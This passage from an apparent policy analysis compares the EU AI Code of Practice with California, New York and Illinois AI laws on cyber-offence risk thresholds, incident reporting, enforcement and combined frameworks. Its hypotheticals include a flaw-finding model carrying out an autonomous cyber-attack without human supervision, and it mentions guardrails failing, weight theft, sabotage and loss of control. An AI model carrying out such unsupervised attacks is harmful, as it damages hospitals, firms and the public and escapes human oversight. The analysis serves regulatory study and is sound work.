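A company can tell fairly easily whether the state laws apply to it, because that depends on training compute and revenue. Whether the EU rules apply is more open to dispute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to fall under the systemic-risk rules. On this reading, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk and so fall outside the rules. That would give developers another argument against being covered, which would be a problem for cyber offence, where guardrails have failed within days.

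However, the EU's instruction about which risks to assess is simpler for a company that has signed the Code, because the company must always assess cyber offence. In the states, it must first decide whether an incident above the figures is foreseeable and whether the model would be acting without meaningful supervision. Human direction alone would exclude both the extortion attacks and the attack on the hospitals, so the figures often don't determine whether a risk must be assessed.

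The state laws partly address the problem of baselines. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones. The Code has no such rule. But the exclusion covers only information and does not settle how to compare two agents that can both break into a network.

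### Action before release

None of the current state laws forbids the release of a dangerous model. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred a developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The harm figure therefore helped set a limit on releases, although "unreasonable" still left much open to dispute. The amended Act still contains a harm figure but no longer includes the ban.

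US state laws can still hold developers to their own commitments. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and there are similar fines elsewhere (METR, 2026). A promise not to sell a top-tier model without certain safeguards is therefore enforceable if it is in the framework, but the law does not require the company to make it.

The Code requires the developer to stop if the risk is unacceptable, but lets the developer define "unacceptable". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code gives too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. The paper somewhat overstates those requirements, since it includes quantitative risk indicators among them and the final Code accepts estimates in words. But the criticism is fair for cyber offence, because the Code clearly tells the developer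 of the flaw-finding model to stop if the risk is unacceptable but gives little help in recognising when it is.

### Reporting after harm

A damage threshold is hard to apply in the first days after an attack, when nobody knows the final cost. Suppose an autonomous attack begins on 1 March and the developer learns of its model's role the same day. The estimated damage is $400 million on 4 March and passes $1 billion only on 1 June, as repair bills come in.

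Under the Code, the first report is due by 6 March. If the developer discovers only on 1 June that the event is a critical safety incident, its report is due by 16 June in California and by 4 June in New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois report would be due earlier if the facts had already supported a reasonable belief that damage would exceed $1 billion. Their 72-hour deadline is shorter than the Code's five days, but in this case it could produce a report three months later. A careful company would report early and amend the report later, which the state laws allow.

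Whether deaths are easier to count than dollar losses depends on the attack. If an attack shuts down a hospital's systems, some patients may die after delayed treatment, and doctors may disagree about which of them would have survived without the delay. The developer could be left with an estimate of between 40 and 70 deaths, with a state's threshold in the middle of that range.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises both the AI Act and SB 53 for requiring harm before most reporting begins. A developer may detect the theft of its weights but be unable to see how the thieves use them. The paper would allow escalation before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. The theft of the flaw-finding model's weights could well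 meet all three conditions.

The criticism applies to the Act's definition of a serious incident, but it applies less to the Code. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious theft of weights within five days, even if no one has used them. Under the state laws, the company would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury. The paper quotes a version of the California rule that also mentions property damage, but that version comes from the chapter on whistleblowers, and the definition for incident reports is narrower.

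### Proof by a regulator

Neither the AI Office nor a state attorney general needs a harm figure to prove that a company failed to publish a document or broke a specific promise. But to penalise a company for not reporting the autonomous attack, California's attorney general would have to show that the damage exceeded $1 billion, that it came from one incident and that nobody was meaningfully supervising the model. Accountants can help establish the damage, but the other two points depend on logs that the attackers or the developer may hold. The AI Office would only have to show that the breach was serious and that the developer knew of its model's role, though a court might interpret "serious" differently.

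The figures are more useful against false statements. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the developer says publicly that its model poses no such risk while its own analysis predicts a $1.5 billion attack by an unsupervised agent, the attorney general can test a specific claim. A statement that "systemic risk is acceptable" is much harder to disprove, because the company chose the meaning of "acceptable".

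Illinois's auditors will make some violations easier to find. From 2028 they must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the framework rules, and describe any material deviations. They will have access to unredacted material, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. But they will be checking compliance, so they could certify that a company had followed a framework with very weak thresholds.

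Penalties affect how much the wording matters, because even a clear obligation can be cheap to ignore. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of about that size is 3 per cent. Under all three state laws, only large developers can be penalised for failing to report incidents, although smaller ones must report too.

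### The case for figures

With a casualty or dollar threshold, a company's engineers can decide which scenarios deserve weeks of work and which they can dismiss quickly, and a new employee can understand the threshold without having followed the debate about systemic risk. But the threshold describes outcomes, whereas the developer's decisions before release are about models. As with OpenAI's own figures for severe harm, an outsider can't tell from the threshold when the company would act.

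Figures could also let regulators compare companies. If one developer put the yearly chance of an attack costing more than $1 billion at 0.5 per cent and another put it at 3 per cent, a regulator could ask why the second estimate was six times as high. But no state requires developers to publish such a probability. Developers' frameworks describe methods, and their release documents summarise assessments, which may be entirely in words.

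The most attractive argument for figures is that they leave less room for dispute. Once investigators have confirmed 60 deaths, a company cannot deny that the toll exceeds the threshold of 50. But it can still dispute how many incidents there were, whether the human role was meaningful, and whether the risk was foreseeable. The attack on the hospitals may therefore fall outside the law even though nobody disputes the number of deaths. This is partly a fault of these statutes, and a legislature could keep the figure but drop the condition on human oversight.

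### The case for wording

The Code's wording lets a developer act on evidence it has before anyone is hurt. If the flaw-finding model writes working exploits for popular software, the developer can place it in a tier without first predicting a billion-dollar disaster. SB 53 is about risk too, so its figures also apply to forecasts, but these forecasts are difficult. The developer has to estimate how bad the worst plausible incident would be, and cyber-attacks of that size are too rare to provide much data. Capability tests are also imperfect, but the developer can repeat them.

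Qualitative wording can also cover harm that accumulates. Many attacks on mid-sized firms may damage an economy more than one famous attack, and the Code lets a developer consider them together. A figure could do this too if the law counted damage over a year instead of a single incident, so the extortion scenario is an argument against the states' choice of figure rather than against figures in general. However, a yearly total would bring back the problem of attributing damage to one model.

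The EU wording covers accumulated harm only if the developer interprets it that way. A company that takes "large-scale sophisticated" to mean individual attacks could leave out the extortion scenario, and the public might never know, because the full assessment goes only to the AI Office. The US state laws require large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions. Outsiders would understand the Code's wording better if they could see how each company had interpreted it.

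### Combining the two

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes connecting harm figures to measurable capabilities. For misuse risks such as cyber offence, it starts from expected harm and builds on the scenario models of Murray and colleagues. It links indicators such as benchmark scores to the inputs of those scenario models, so that a developer can work backwards from a limit on harm to a test score.

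In an invented version for the extortion scenario, the limit is €1.6 billion of added damage a year. There are 120 groups that each make 10 attempts, every success costs €50 million, and the damage without the model is €200 million. If *p* is the chance of success,

120 × 10 × p × €50 million − €200 million = €1.6 billion

so *p* is 3 per cent. Suppose that the chance of success rises in proportion to the model's score on hacking challenges, and that a score of 60 per cent corresponds to a 4 per cent chance. The tier then starts at a score of 45 per cent. The flaw-finding model, which scored 60 per cent, is above it, and the developer knows this before release.

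The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With 240 groups instead of 120, *p* would be 1.5 per cent and the tier would start at a score of 22.5 per cent. The weakest assumption is the link between scores and successful attacks, because nobody has good data on it. Still, the AI Office could see which assumption to challenge.

The paper cites the figures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a regulator could not use them directly in this method. The states' $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, while expected harm is a total over many possible incidents. For cyber-attacks, the state definition also leaves out most of the human misuse that the method is meant to measure.

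In a simpler combination, the AI Office could say in guidance that it presumes an attack to be large-scale if it could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than €1 billion in damage, whoever directs it. The autonomous attack and the attack on the hospitals would qualify. Below those figures the existing wording would still apply, so the developer would have to judge the outage and the extortion attacks as it does now. The Act's compute threshold already works as a presumption.

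Companies might treat the floor as the point where their duties begin and ignore anything smaller. Clear examples of incidents below the figures, such as a two-day blackout or a series of attacks on hospitals that kills nobody, would help. This option is probably better for now because it doesn't require agreement on how test scores translate into damage.

New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to ask for reports on serious break-ins that fall below the Act's casualty and dollar thresholds, although developers could object that it was rewriting the legislature's definition.

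### One document for both regimes

Companies already combine the two regimes in their written frameworks, as OpenAI does in its Frontier Governance Framework. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control among the risks covered. A later description in Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* adds harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four specified risks but has no counterpart in SB 53. Anthropic's list therefore matches the European one more closely than California requires.

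This is possible because the regimes require similar documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that a regularly updated safety framework is one of four measures that appear repeatedly in US and international legislation. METR (2025) based its sample framework primarily on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. That order is sensible because a developer that starts with the Code already has measurable tiers and a rule for stopping. It can then add California's requirements, such as publishing the framework and publicly justifying any material change within 30 days.

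Incident reports are harder to combine. The states can accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of their own, but not with the EU's. After the autonomous attack, the developer would have to report separately to the AI Office and each state, with different deadlines. The practical solution is to prepare one set of facts for the earliest deadline and send it to every authority, even before the damage reaches $1 billion.

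Using one framework for both regimes can also weaken a company's commitments. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise cyber tier gives the attorney general something definite to enforce. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer "meaningful uplift" to "half of all 40-hour challenges". The AI Office is better placed than the states to object, because the Code requires measurable tiers.
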